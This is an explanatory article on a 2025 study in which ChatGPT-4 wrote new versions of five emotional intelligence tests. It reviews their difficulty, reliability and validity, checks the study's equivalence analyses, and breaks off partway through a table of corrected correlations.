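# Katja Schlegel's study of emotional intelligence tests written by ChatGPT-4

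## How ChatGPT-4 wrote the tests and how they were checked

Emotional intelligence tests measure how well people recognize, understand and manage emotions in themselves and others. A new test takes a long time to make because developers typically collect many emotional situations through interviews, turn them into test items and then try the items out in extensive validation studies. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) examined whether a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, could write the tests. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 write new versions of five published tests, and 467 people then took both an old and a new version.

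The lead author, Katja Schlegel, is a psychologist at the University of Bern in Switzerland who specializes in building tests of this kind. She wrote her thesis on a test of emotion recognition, and *Dr. Katja Schlegel*, a University of Geneva profile page, lists four published tests that she developed with colleagues. She co-wrote three of the five original tests used in the 2025 study, one with Klaus Scherer and two with Marcello Mortillaro, who is also an author of the study. Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts published the other two in 2008. The researchers running the comparison therefore knew what an item in these formats has to contain, but they were not neutral outsiders.

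In the first part of the study, six language models took the five tests and answered 81% of the items correctly on average, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. Writing items is harder than answering them, because the model has to come up with a believable situation, a good answer and tempting wrong answers, rather than just pick the best option. Schlegel and colleagues regarded writing items as the more rigorous test of whether ChatGPT-4's output is consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions, and they expected the new tests to differ from the old ones only slightly, if at all.

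### Ability emotional intelligence and scoring keys

Ability emotional intelligence is skill at recognizing, understanding and managing emotions, measured by tasks with right and wrong answers. The word "ability" distinguishes it from emotional intelligence measured by self-rating questionnaires, on which people can claim to be good listeners without showing it.

All five tests use situational judgment items, which present a short scenario followed by response options, one or more of which count as correct. *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, a University of Geneva press release on the study, gives an example. A colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being praised for it. The test-taker chooses the most effective of four reactions: arguing with the colleague, talking to his superior, silently resenting the colleague or stealing an idea back. The correct answer is talking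 to his superior.

Not everybody would agree, because arguing with the colleague isn't obviously foolish, and in some workplaces going to the boss would make things worse. An arithmetic test doesn't have this problem, but in an emotional intelligence test somebody has to decide which answers count as correct. The list of those answers is the scoring key, and the keys for the original tests came from different sources.

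| Test | What test-takers do | Basis of the original key | Items in the full original | Items ChatGPT-4 wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) | Choose the most effective action for a person in a negative situation | Expert judgment | 44 | 18 |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) | Choose the emotion a person most likely feels, or its likely cause | Appraisal theory | 42 | 19 |
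| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, Blends (GEMOK-Blends) | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Theory and data on the cues for each emotion | 20 | 20 |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), Regulation | Choose the two thoughts they would have in an upsetting work situation | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 28 | 28 |
| GECo, Management | Choose how they would act toward an emotional colleague or client | Conflict management theory | 20 | 20 |

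The STEU's answer key is based on appraisal theory, which ties each emotion to a particular way of evaluating a situation. Relief, for instance, goes with something unpleasant ending. The key for GECo Management is based on conflict management theory, which specifies when it is best to give in, compromise, stand firm and so on. ChatGPT-4 set the key for the tests it generated.

### What makes a test good

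Test difficulty is the average share of items that test-takers answer correctly, so a higher figure means an easier test. No single value is ideal, but an item that nearly everybody gets right or nearly everybody gets wrong is of little use for distinguishing between test-takers.

Internal consistency is how far the items of a test rise and fall together across people. If the items all draw on the same skill, someone who does well on one should tend to do well on the others. One way to measure this is the average item-total correlation: for each item, take the correlation between people's scores on that item and their scores on the test as a whole, then average over the items. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The better-known measure is Cronbach's alpha, which also depends on how long the test is. For *k* items with a similar spread of scores and an average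 correlation of *r* with one another, it comes to

α = *k* · *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

Twenty items with an average correlation of 0.10 give an alpha of about 0.69, and an average of 0.05 gives about 0.51. Weakly correlated items can therefore still add up to a fairly dependable total score. But a high alpha does not show what the items have in common, and a test made of twenty reworded copies of one question would have a very high alpha.

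Test developers therefore also want construct validity, which is evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure. People who do well on one test of emotional intelligence should also do well on a different test of the same kind of skill. They should also do somewhat better than others on a vocabulary test, because ability emotional intelligence overlaps with crystallized intelligence, the knowledge people build up over their lives. Schlegel and colleagues checked whether each generated test showed these two correlations about as strongly as its original.

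Finally, Cohen's d is a way of comparing differences across tests and rating scales. It expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because each participant took both versions of a test, the d values for scores and ratings in this study rest on the differences within each person:

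d = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

If those differences have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a d of 0.2 amounts to three percentage points, or a little over half an item on a 19-item test.

### From solving the items to writing them

Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 take each test ten times, giving it the original instructions and items. They then continued the conversation from the first run to generate the new items.

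The researchers then gave ChatGPT-4 the correct answers to the items it had missed. Over the ten runs, it averaged between 72% and 87% correct, depending on the test, so the corrections probably covered about 13% to 28% of the items. The conversation then contained the original test and, in effect, all the correct answers.

Schlegel and colleagues then told ChatGPT-4 to write as many new items as each original test had and to define the correct answers itself. For the STEM and the STEU, they asked for only 18 and 19 items, to match the published short forms. They tried to get all the items for a test from a single prompt, which they revised repeatedly, checking the output each time, until the items met the same formal criteria as the originals. For example, the scenarios had to cover the same emotions, and the response options had to contain the right strategies. In GECo Management, each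 item needed five options, each representing a different style of handling conflict. The final prompts and all the generated items are in the study's supplement.

This procedure limits what the results can show in two ways. ChatGPT-4 had the original test throughout, so the study is about extending an existing test and leaves open whether it could design a good one from a description alone. The criteria for accepting a prompt were also about form, so an item could meet them and still be far too easy or have a wrong answer marked as correct.

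The answer keys are a bigger worry, because Schlegel and colleagues mention no expert check of ChatGPT-4's answers in their account of the method. Strictly speaking, a participant's score on a generated test therefore measures how often that person agrees with ChatGPT-4. When few people get a generated item "right", the item may be hard or its key may be bad, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. The same people also took the original test, which has an independent key, and this provides an indirect check. If ChatGPT-4's keys were mostly wrong, we would have no reason to expect people who scored well on the original to score well on the new version.

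It is also unclear when ChatGPT-4 wrote the items. Schlegel and colleagues date the solving runs to December 2024 and January 2025. But Sommer and Schlegel (2023) had already registered the project in *The use of generative artificial intelligence in the creation of emotional intelligence tests*, and the plans for three of the validation studies date from October 2023. ChatGPT-4 was originally meant to solve each test only once. Perhaps it did that single run and then wrote the items in 2023, and the repeat runs came later, but this is a guess. The date matters to anyone trying to repeat the procedure, because OpenAI revised its GPT-4 models several times in between.

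### Were the new scenarios just copies?

A model that has just read a test could produce a "new" one by changing the names and rewording the sentences. To check whether ChatGPT-4 had done this, Schlegel and colleagues recruited 434 native English speakers in the UK and the US through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants. They had not registered a plan for this part in advance.

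The raters compared scenarios without their response options. Together they rated every possible pairing of a new scenario with an original one from the same test, which made 792 pairs for the STEM (44 times 18) and 3,174 for all five tests. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a scale from 1 (very different) to 7 (very similar), and each pair received six to eight ratings. The instructions reserved "very similar" for situations that were almost identical apart from the wording or the names. To check attention, the researchers included three paraphrases in every batch and dropped anyone who did not rate all three at 6 or 7.

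Schlegel and colleagues then picked out the original scenario that raters had found most similar to each of the 105 new ones. In 60 cases, this closest match had an average rating at or below 4, the middle of the scale. Thirteen new scenarios (12%) had a rating of 5 or more with at least one original. Five of these were among the 18 STEM scenarios and five among the 28 for GECo Regulation. The STEU had two, GEMOK-Blends one and GECo Management none.

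One of the flagged pairs, with a rating of 6.4, comes from the STEM:

- **ChatGPT-4's scenario:** Karen's favorite coworker, Sam, moves to another branch, and Karen feels quite lonely.
- **Original scenario:** Wai-Hin leaves for a new job after years of sharing an office with Connie, and Connie loses touch with her.

Schlegel and colleagues argue that the flagged pairs share a setting or a topic but differ in the specific situation, the target emotion or both. For example, none of the original STEM scenarios mentions loneliness. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT-4 did not simply paraphrase the original items.

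Overall, ChatGPT-4 does not seem to have just reworded the original tests. That would have produced many ratings of 6 and 7, as the deliberate paraphrases were meant to, but only four of the 105 scenarios had a closest match rated above 6. The argument is weaker for Karen and Sam. Both scenarios describe little more than losing a friend at work, and loneliness is an obvious response to that. However, the original STEM also repeats this theme, and raters matched Karen's scenario with two other originals in which somebody misses contact with people at work. Nobody rated the originals against each other, so there is no baseline for how much overlap is normal within a test of this kind. The raters also never saw the response options, so they could not have noticed any copying there.

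### The five validation studies

To see how the new tests worked in practice, Schlegel and colleagues ran five studies on Prolific, one for each test. All participants were native English speakers from the US and the UK. Nobody could take part in more than one study, and none of the similarity raters took part.

| Test under study | Participants | Average age | Second emotional intelligence test | Preregistered |
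|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM, short form | 90 | 39.4 | GECo Management | No |
| STEU, short form | 94 | 37.1 | GEMOK-Blends | Yes |
| GEMOK-Blends | 91 | 35.5 | STEU, short form | No |
| GECo Regulation | 95 | 36.9 | STEM, short form | Yes |
| GECo Management | 97 | 38.5 | STEM, short form | Yes |

These numbers leave out seven people whom the researchers excluded for finishing in under 15 minutes, scoring extremely low on one of the tests or failing both attention checks. Researchers preregister a study by filing a dated plan before they collect the data, which makes it harder to adjust the hypotheses to fit the results.

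Each participant took both the original and the generated version, so any difference between the versions can't come from one group being better at such tests than another. The order was random, which evens out the effects of practice and fatigue. The researchers advertised the study only as rating emotional situations and filling in psychological questionnaires. They never mentioned AI, so they gave participants no reason to be more suspicious of one version than the other.

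After every item, participants rated how realistic and how clear it was on sliders from 0 to 100. They also sorted the scenarios of each version into piles, which measured how varied the scenarios were. They then took a 20-item vocabulary test, choosing the meaning of words such as "rouble", and finally the second emotional intelligence test.

Earlier researchers had used statistical methods to select the items in the short forms of the STEM and the STEU from the full tests. ChatGPT-4's items went to participants as a first draft, without any such selection. In the GEMOK-Blends study, one of its items was mistakenly given the wrong response options. The researchers excluded that item from the analysis, so ChatGPT-4's version of the test has 19 items instead of 20.

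Schlegel and colleagues chose sample sizes for the individual studies that would let them detect medium effects. They calculated that 34 people would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.5 between two averages, and 82 people would be enough for a correlation of 0.30. Samples of 90 to 97 exceed both minimums but can easily miss smaller effects, particularly differences between two correlations. The researchers therefore planned to test their main hypotheses on all 467 participants together.

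## What happened with each of the five tests

ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM was so easy that almost everybody did well on it. Its GEMOK-Blends was much harder than the original, and its STEU was almost exactly as hard as the original. The table gives the figures Schlegel and colleagues reported, with the original test first and the generated test second. An asterisk marks a difference that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making the same comparison on five tests.

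| Test | Average score (0–1) | Clarity (0–100) | Realism (0–100) | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM, short form | 0.69 / 0.93* | 84.8 / 89.1* | 86.3 / 87.1 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.35 |
| STEU, short form | 0.63 / 0.62 | 76.4 / 84.9* | 82.4 / 86.5* | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.42 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 0.68 / 0.47* | 86.0 / 73.6* | 81.7 / 75.7* | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.27 |
| GECo Regulation | 0.54 / 0.65* | 80.6 / 82.6* | 73.3 / 76.9* | 0.76 / 0.94* | 0.74 |
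| GECo Management | 0.54 / 0.49* | 77.7 / 80.3* | 74.7 / 78.0* | 0.49 / 0.43 | 0.42 |

The last column needs some care. Chance plays a part in every test score, and it weakens the correlation between any two tests. In classical test theory, the highest correlation to expect between two tests is

maximum *r* = √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from chance. Using alpha as the reliability gives a rough ceiling. Two tests with alphas of 0.50 should correlate at no more than about 0.50, even if they measure exactly the same skill. A correlation of 0.42 would be close to perfect for that pair and mediocre for two tests with alphas of 0.90.

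### STEM: managing emotions

In one original STEM item, Surbhi starts a new job where nobody is particularly friendly. The four options are to have fun with friends outside work, concentrate on the job, make an effort to talk to people, or leave for a better workplace.

*Measurement of ability emotional intelligence* (Austin, 2010) describes how MacCann and Roberts built this test. They took the situations from interviews with 50 people and had another 99 people suggest responses. They then picked four responses for each situation and asked experts to assess them. ChatGPT-4 had to invent 18 situations with four actions each and decide which action was best, all by itself.

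Participants got 93% of the generated items right, compared with 69% of the original ones. Cohen's d for the difference was about 1.8, and 0.8 is conventionally considered a large effect.

An item that almost everyone gets right does little to distinguish people. If 45 of 90 people get an item right, it separates each of them from each of the 45 who get it wrong, which makes 2,025 pairs. If 84 get it right, it separates only 504 pairs. On the generated STEM, the average participant missed little more than one of the 18 items, and a perfect score was only about one standard deviation above the average. People who are good at managing emotions and people who are excellent at it therefore got nearly the same score, but the test could still pick out those who do unusually badly.

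The published short form also measures weaker test-takers more precisely than stronger ones, but the difference is much smaller. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Properties and Criterion Validity of STEU-B and STEM-B in Chinese Context*, gave a Chinese translation to 904 employees and found it most informative about people somewhat below average. But the share of correct answers ranged from 36% on the hardest item to 83% on the easiest, so some items challenged the better test-takers too.

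ChatGPT-4's version may have been so easy because some of its scenarios pose simpler problems. In one, Susan is anxious about flying and has a trip coming up. In the most similar original scenario, Martina has a phobia of flying and has just won a highly sought-after contract, but has to fly to the location. Martina stands to lose something whatever she does, while ordinary good advice would probably cover Susan's problem.

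The response options matter at least as much as the scenarios. *The Enhancing Role of Emotion Regulation*, a study of adolescents that used a Portuguese translation, includes the options for the original item about two office mates who lose touch. One option is to call the friend and suggest lunch or coffee. Another is to invite her for a chat but also make friends with her replacement. Both are sensible, so picking the one the experts preferred takes some judgment. If a model writes one sensible action and three poor ones, nearly everyone will choose correctly. This probably explains the many very easy items that Schlegel and colleagues found in the generated STEM, though an average score can't confirm it.

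Alpha doesn't reveal the problem. The generated test's alpha was 0.58, slightly higher than the original's 0.48, and the difference was well within what chance could produce. The original's alpha was unusually low in this sample. Yan and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.84 from the study that developed the short form and found 0.75 themselves, and *Emotional intelligence and emotion information processing* reports 0.62 for another sample. With alphas of 0.48 and 0.58, the two versions could be expected to correlate at about 0.53 at most. Their actual correlation of 0.35 shows a real but partial overlap, and the bunching of scores near the top of the generated test probably lowered it.

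### STEU: understanding emotions

In one original STEU item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose his emotion from joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. In six of the 42 items in the full test, test-takers are given the emotion and choose its most likely cause. In one of these, Quan feels surprised while talking to his wife.

The answer key comes from the psychologist Ira Roseman's version of appraisal theory. In this theory, as Yan and colleagues explain, 17 emotions arise from combinations of seven judgments about a situation, such as whether it fits the person's motives, who caused it and how certain it is. *New approaches to measuring emotional intelligence*, the thesis that introduced both the STEU and the STEM, argues that scores are easier to interpret when answers are compared with a standard rather than with a group's opinions. Austin cautions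 that the answers are correct within Roseman's theory, but nobody can verify them objectively. ChatGPT-4 had to write 19 situations that each pointed to one emotion more than to the others.

At first sight, ChatGPT-4 wrote the test items very well. Participants got 62% of the generated items right and 63% of the originals. They also rated the generated items 8.5 points higher for clarity and about four points higher for realism.

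But alpha fell from 0.41 to 0.11. By the formula for alpha, these values imply an average correlation between two items of about 0.035 for the original and less than 0.01 for the generated version. Knowing that someone got one of ChatGPT-4's items right was therefore almost no help in predicting whether they would get another right. The right average difficulty doesn't prevent this, because a test of 19 unrelated trivia questions could also have an average of 62%.

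Schlegel and colleagues call this drop in alpha significant, but the corrected p-value in their table is 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They are probably referring to the uncorrected result, since their test statistic (χ² = 4.247) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 before the correction. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but it could be partly due to chance in this sample.

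The original STEU also has a history of low internal consistency. Austin lists alphas of 0.71 and 0.43 from MacCann and Roberts's two studies and found 0.48 among British students. Dropping the 12 weakest items raised that only to 0.58, and Austin concluded that the items needed more work. The short form has had higher alphas, with 0.63 in the study that developed it and 0.72 in the Chinese sample. The weakness therefore predates ChatGPT-4's version, which seems to have made it worse.

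One possible reason is that some of the generated scenarios name the character's feeling. In one, Chris feels "a wave of contentment" as he looks at artwork he has spent weeks perfecting. In another, Olivia feels fulfilled when she sees the smiles of children she volunteered to help. Test-takers can simply look for the answer option closest to the named feeling. The original scenario that raters found most similar to both describes only a person reaching a goal by their own actions, so test-takers have to infer the emotion. If other generated items also require an inference, the test mixes two different tasks. Naming the feeling would also help explain why participants found the items so clear.

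The correlation of 0.42 with the original test is puzzling, because alphas of 0.41 and 0.11 would limit it to about 0.21. An alpha of 0.11 would mean that the scores came almost entirely from luck, which limits how strongly they can correlate with any other measure.

Alpha can underestimate reliability when a test's items draw on different skills, and Austin suggests that this may be true of tests like the STEU. For example, someone may understand joy well and sadness poorly. If both versions cover the same emotions, these strengths and weaknesses would show up in both, even though the items within each version are only weakly related. The full STEM offers some support for the general point. Its alphas are between 0.61 and 0.68 in the three samples that Austin compares, but *Emotional intelligence and emotion information processing* gives its test-retest reliability, the correlation between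 people's scores when they take the test twice, as 0.85.

Chance could also explain the result. With 94 participants, a correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true value from about 0.24 to 0.57, and the alphas are uncertain too. The generated STEU is probably more reliable than its alpha suggests, but it isn't suitable for comparing individuals until someone finds out which items work.

### GEMOK-Blends: recognizing mixed emotions

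The two emotions in a GEMOK-Blends story can occur together or one after the other. In one item from the original test, Rachel is at a concert by her favorite band. Before the show she feels like singing and dancing. When the singer starts her favorite song, her heart beats faster and she closes her eyes, wishing the moment would last forever. Test-takers choose from five pairs of emotions, including "happiness and pleasure", "joy and happiness" and "joy and pride".

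These options are similar, so test-takers have to use the details of the story to choose between them. The original test used five kinds of cue: how the person sees the situation, what they feel, what they want to do, how they express themselves and what happens in their body. To do the same, ChatGPT-4 had to include the right cues for two emotions in every story without suggesting a third.

ChatGPT-4 had trouble writing this test. After the researchers excluded the one item with the wrong response options, participants got 47% of the generated items right, compared with 68% of the originals (d = 1.3). That is still well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Participants also rated the generated version 12 points lower for clarity and 6 points lower for realism. On the other four tests, they found ChatGPT-4's items clearer than the originals.

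One of the generated stories could fit emotions other than the intended ones. Ben watches his son stumble over some notes in a piano recital. His heart skips a beat, and he remembers his own failures as a musician. The boy then recovers and finishes to applause. Schlegel and colleagues give the target emotions as sadness and pride. But a reader could just as well conclude that Ben was afraid when his son stumbled and relieved when he recovered, and the story doesn't describe Ben's reaction to the applause.

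The most similar original story, about a father watching his daughter's ice-skating show, gives far more clues to what he feels. Robert smiles widely, his heartbeat quickens, he feels like jumping up from his seat and telling everybody around him about his daughter, and he wants the show to go on forever. Ben's story is about two-thirds as long, and most of it is about the boy and the audience. It gives little sign that Ben feels sadness and pride, though that may still have been the best choice given the other response options.

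According to Schlegel and colleagues, the generated GEMOK-Blends included several items that only a few people answered correctly. If such an item is hard but sound, the few who get it right should mostly do well on the rest of the test. If the answer key is wrong, the best test-takers will do no better on the item than the others and may even agree on a different answer. Test developers therefore check how each item correlates with the total score and which wrong answers high scorers choose. An expert would also have to read the item, since these checks can miss a mistake in the key that affects most of the test.

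The average item-total correlation was 0.13 in the generated version and 0.19 in the original, so the generated items tended to favor people with higher scores, but only weakly. The whole key is therefore unlikely to have been wrong, although a few items could still be bad. Alpha was 0.43, not significantly different from the original's 0.57. The correlation between the two versions was 0.27, the lowest of the five tests and about half of the 0.50 that these alphas would allow.

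A departure from the original is not necessarily an error. *Development and Validation of an Ability Measure of Emotion Understanding*, which reviews tests of this kind, describes the validity evidence for both GEMOK and the GECo as limited because they are newer. However, the low clarity ratings do not depend on the original being right, and they suggest that much of the added difficulty came from vague stories rather than subtle ones.

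ChatGPT-4 averaged 80% when it took the original GEMOK-Blends. It evidently finds it easier to identify two emotions from cues that someone else has carefully arranged than to arrange the cues itself.

### GECo Regulation: handling one's own emotions

In the Regulation part of the GECo, the test-taker is the person with the problem. In one original item, your boss complains that you neglected other projects while successfully completing a very important one. You then choose which two of four thoughts you would have. Two are helpful, such as remembering the client's praise, and two are unhelpful, such as deciding that the boss is always unfair to you. You get a full point for choosing both helpful thoughts and half a point for choosing one. ChatGPT-4 had to write 28 situations of this kind, each with two helpful and two unhelpful thoughts.

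Because of the half points, the average score is not the share of items answered correctly. Somebody who picked two thoughts at random every time would average 0.50. Participants averaged 0.54 on the original, so they chose unhelpful thoughts nearly as often as helpful ones. However, the standard deviation was 0.12, and random choices on 28 items would give about 0.05, so participants weren't just guessing. Some consistently chose helpful thoughts more often than others.

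On the generated version of GECo Regulation, the average score rose to 0.65 and the standard deviation to 0.21, so unlike the STEM, the test became easier and its scores also varied more. Alpha rose from 0.76 to 0.94, the only difference in alpha that stayed significant after the correction. The correlation between the two versions was 0.74, by far the highest of the five tests and not far below the ceiling of about 0.85. By these figures, GECo Regulation looks like ChatGPT-4's most successful test.

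An alpha of 0.94 can also be a sign that the items repeat one another. The average correlation between two items works out at about 0.36 for the generated test, compared with 0.10 for the original. Participants also sorted the generated scenarios into fewer piles than they did the original ones.

Alternatively, ChatGPT-4 may have made the helpful thoughts too easy to tell from the unhelpful ones. The instructions ask what you *would* think, not what it would be best to think. People who want to give the ideal answer could then do so on all 28 items, while people who answer honestly would admit to some unhelpful thoughts. That would produce a wide spread of scores and a very high alpha, but part of the spread would come from how people approached the test. The strong correlation with the original test doesn't rule this out, because the original has the same instructions and the same approach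 would raise scores on it too. A follow-up study could ask one group what they would think and another what it would be best to think, then compare their scores.

### GECo Management: handling other people's emotions

The Management part has the most demanding format, because each item's five options must cover five styles of handling conflict: accommodating the other person, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding the issue. In one original item, a colleague tells you in tears that he is losing his job and that you will take over his projects, but you have a meeting in ten minutes. The options range from listening to him for a while, at the risk of being late, to canceling the meeting and starting the handover at once.

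Each style is the correct answer in four of the 20 original items, so a test-taker who always chooses the kindest-sounding response will not score highly. This makes the items difficult to write, because a scenario has to include circumstances that make, for example, avoidance better than collaboration.

ChatGPT-4's version of this test came close to the original. Participants scored 49% on it and 54% on the original, a difference of one item in 20 (d = 0.40). They rated the generated items about three points higher for both clarity and realism, and the alphas of 0.43 and 0.49 did not differ significantly. The correlation between the versions was 0.42, the same as for the STEU, but the low alphas here limit it to about 0.46. The two versions therefore seem to measure nearly the same thing.

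The strict format of GECo Management may have helped. Every option has to represent a recognized way of dealing with conflict, and each of those is reasonable in some situation, so it is harder to write a wrong answer that everyone can dismiss. In a STEM item, a model can fill the options with actions nobody would recommend.

But neither version measures this skill very precisely. If alpha is a fair guide to their reliability, chance accounts for about half of the variation in scores on the original test and slightly more than half on the generated one.

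## What the five studies show together

Schlegel and colleagues compared the original and generated tests on seven properties, using data from all 467 participants. They concluded that the two sets were equivalent only in difficulty. Even that result is an average over some tests that were much too easy, some that were much too hard and some that were about right.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

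In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that there is no difference and calculate how surprising their data would be if that were true. If the data are unsurprising, there may be no difference, or the study may have been too small to detect one. A coin that lands heads six times in ten tosses could be fair, but ten tosses don't show that it is. Psychologists often overlook this. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result.

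Nobody can show that a difference is exactly zero, but researchers can show that it is too small to matter. Drug researchers developed equivalence testing for this purpose, for example to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. They first decide how large a difference would have to be to matter. They then run two tests, one against the possibility that the true difference lies at or beyond the lower limit and one against the same possibility at the upper limit. If they can reject both, they call the two things equivalent. When the same people take both versions of a test and the limits are 0.20 standard deviations in either direction, the two test statistics are

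t₁ = (*d* + 0.20) · √*N*

t₂ = (*d* − 0.20) · √*N*

With 467 people, equivalence requires t₁ to be above about 1.65 and t₂ below about −1.65. The pooled difference in difficulty was *d* = −0.057, which gives t₁ = 3.1 and t₂ = −5.6, so the versions meet both requirements. This test gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference, lies entirely inside the limits.

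The verdict depends on the limits, which Schlegel and colleagues set at *d* = ±0.20 for differences between averages. They considered this the smallest noticeable difference, though they found no earlier research to base it on. These limits are fairly strict. For example, *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* describes a study that used limits of ±0.6 when comparing response times on four versions of a test.

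Schlegel and colleagues set the limits for differences between correlations at *r* = ±0.15, the average width of the confidence intervals around the correlations in a meta-analysis of emotional intelligence and general intelligence. This is an odd basis for a limit, because the width of a confidence interval depends heavily on sample size and has little to do with how large a difference must be to matter.

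The table shows the pooled results. A negative *d* means that the generated tests had the higher value.

| Property | Original | Generated | Cohen's d (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Published equivalence result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (average score, 0–1) | 0.62 | 0.63 | −0.06 (−0.15 to 0.03) | No | Equivalent |
| Clarity (0–100) | 81.0 | 82.1 | −0.08 (−0.17 to 0.01) | No | Not shown |
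| Realism (0–100) | 79.6 | 80.8 | −0.13 (−0.22 to −0.04) | Yes | No test |
| Item diversity (number of piles) | 6.87 | 6.44 | 0.21 (0.12 to 0.30) | Yes | No test |
| Average item-total correlation | 0.18 | 0.26 | −0.15 (−0.55 to 0.22) | No | Not shown |
| Correlation with another emotional intelligence test | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 (−0.06 to 0.47) | No | Not shown |
| Correlation with vocabulary | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.22 (−0.04 to 0.49) | No | Not shown |

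The researchers ran equivalence tests only where they had found no significant difference, which excluded realism and item diversity. If they could not show equivalence, they would still call the versions similar as long as the 95% interval stayed within the range of small effects or barely left it. The interval for clarity met this rule and the one for realism came close, but the other four extended well past that range.

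Schlegel and colleagues emphasize that every difference was below 0.25 and that no interval extended beyond a medium effect of 0.50. The first statement is correct, but the second conflicts with their figures, because the interval for internal consistency extends to −0.547.

### How the differences in difficulty cancel out

ChatGPT-4's version was easier than the original by 0.24 on the STEM and 0.11 on GECo Regulation. It was harder by 0.21 on GEMOK-Blends, 0.05 on GECo Management and 0.01 on the STEU. The simple average of these differences is

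(0.24 + 0.11 − 0.21 − 0.05 − 0.01) / 5 = 0.016

Overall, the generated tests look less than two percentage points easier than the originals. But the average gap within each pair, ignoring direction, is about 12 percentage points, and four of the five pairs differed significantly. The pooled scores are close mainly because the very easy STEM offsets the very hard GEMOK-Blends.

Pooling the five tests hides the score gap between the original STEM and ChatGPT-4's version, which matters to anyone using that test on its own. Suppose a company gave its staff the original before a training course and ChatGPT-4's version afterward. Their average score would rise by about 24 points even if the course had taught them nothing. Test developers can deal with such a gap by replacing items or converting scores from one version to the other, but only if they know it exists.

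The large number of participants makes the average for these five tests precise, but it doesn't help much in predicting how a sixth test written by ChatGPT-4 would compare. Treating each test's gap as one data point gives a rough 95% interval of −0.19 to +0.23 for the average gap. With so few tests, we can't tell whether ChatGPT-4 tends to write tests that are too easy, too hard or neither.

### Clarity, realism and a probable mix-up of units

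The clarity ratings also offset each other across tests. GEMOK-Blends was rated low and the other four generated tests were rated higher, so the average difference was only about one point.

The published equivalence result for clarity also looks wrong. Schlegel and colleagues report that they could not show equivalence, but their 95% interval runs from −0.174 to 0.008, which is entirely inside the limits of ±0.20. The 90% interval is narrower, so it must be inside them too. By the formula above, t₁ should be about 2.5, which is enough to show equivalence, but they report −1.50.

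The researchers probably entered the limits in the wrong units. They used a software function called t_TOST, and *t_TOST*, its manual page, explains that it reads the limits as raw points unless the user specifies standard deviations. On a clarity scale from 0 to 100, a limit of 0.20 raw points is tiny. The generated items were 1.1 points clearer, with a standard error of about 0.6, so the calculation becomes

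(−1.1 + 0.2) / 0.6 = −1.5

This matches the published figure. But scores run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.20 raw points allows a difference of 20 percentage points, which is very generous. Applying that limit to difficulty gives a t value of about 20, close to the published 19.61. Both published values are consistent with the mistake, though only the analysis script could confirm it.

With limits of 0.20 standard deviations, difficulty would still pass, and clarity would pass too. Realism would narrowly fail, because its 90% interval runs from about −0.203 to −0.051. The correction therefore favors ChatGPT-4, though the clarity result is unimpressive because the average depends on one bad test offsetting four good ones.

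### Internal consistency depends on one test

The average item-total correlation was 0.26 for ChatGPT-4's tests and 0.18 for the originals, where a higher value means that the items are more consistent with one another. In their own analysis, the researchers found neither a significant difference nor equivalence, so ChatGPT-4's higher average could be due to chance.

The generated tests' lead in average item-total correlation comes almost entirely from GECo Regulation, where the average was 0.58 for the generated version and 0.28 for the original. Across the other four tests, the simple averages are about 0.13 for the generated versions and 0.16 for the originals. The generated version had the lower value on three of those four tests and the higher value on the STEM.

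That test's high value may also reflect repetitive items or idealized answers. ChatGPT-4's items were therefore probably no more consistent than the originals in general, and may have been slightly less so.

### How closely the two versions agree

People who did well on an original test also tended to do well on its generated version. The average correlation was 0.46. Schlegel and colleagues call this strong, but it falls a little short of large by the usual benchmarks, which Lakens gives as 0.1 for small, 0.3 for medium and 0.5 for large. GECo Regulation, with a correlation of 0.74, raises this average too, and without it the average drops to about 0.37.

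These correlations look low for two versions of the same test, but low reliability limits how high they can be. Dividing a correlation by that ceiling gives an estimate of what it would be without the influence of chance:

corrected *r* = *r* / √(α₁ × α₂)

For GECo Management, this gives 0.42 / √(0.49 × 0.43), or about 0.91, which is close to a perfect correlation. For GEMOK-Blends, it gives 0.27 / √(0.57 × 0.43), or about 0.55, so the two versions would overlap only partly even without random error in the scores.

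For the STEU, the formula gives 0.42 / √(0.41 × 0.11), or about 1.98. A correlation cannot be higher than 1, so the result is meaningless, probably because the alpha of 0.11 underestimates the generated test's reliability.

The STEU is an extreme case of a general problem. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, simulated unreliable psychological tasks whose true correlation was 0.80. The corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about one in ten was above 1.

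*Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) provides a way to estimate the uncertainty that accounts for the alphas being estimates themselves. The following results are not in the original study but come from applying the two formulas to its published figures.

| Test | Correlation between versions | Corrected correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM, short form | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.29 to 1 |
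| STEU, short form | 0.42 | 1.98 | Not meaningful |
| GEMOK-Blends | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.14 to 0.95 |
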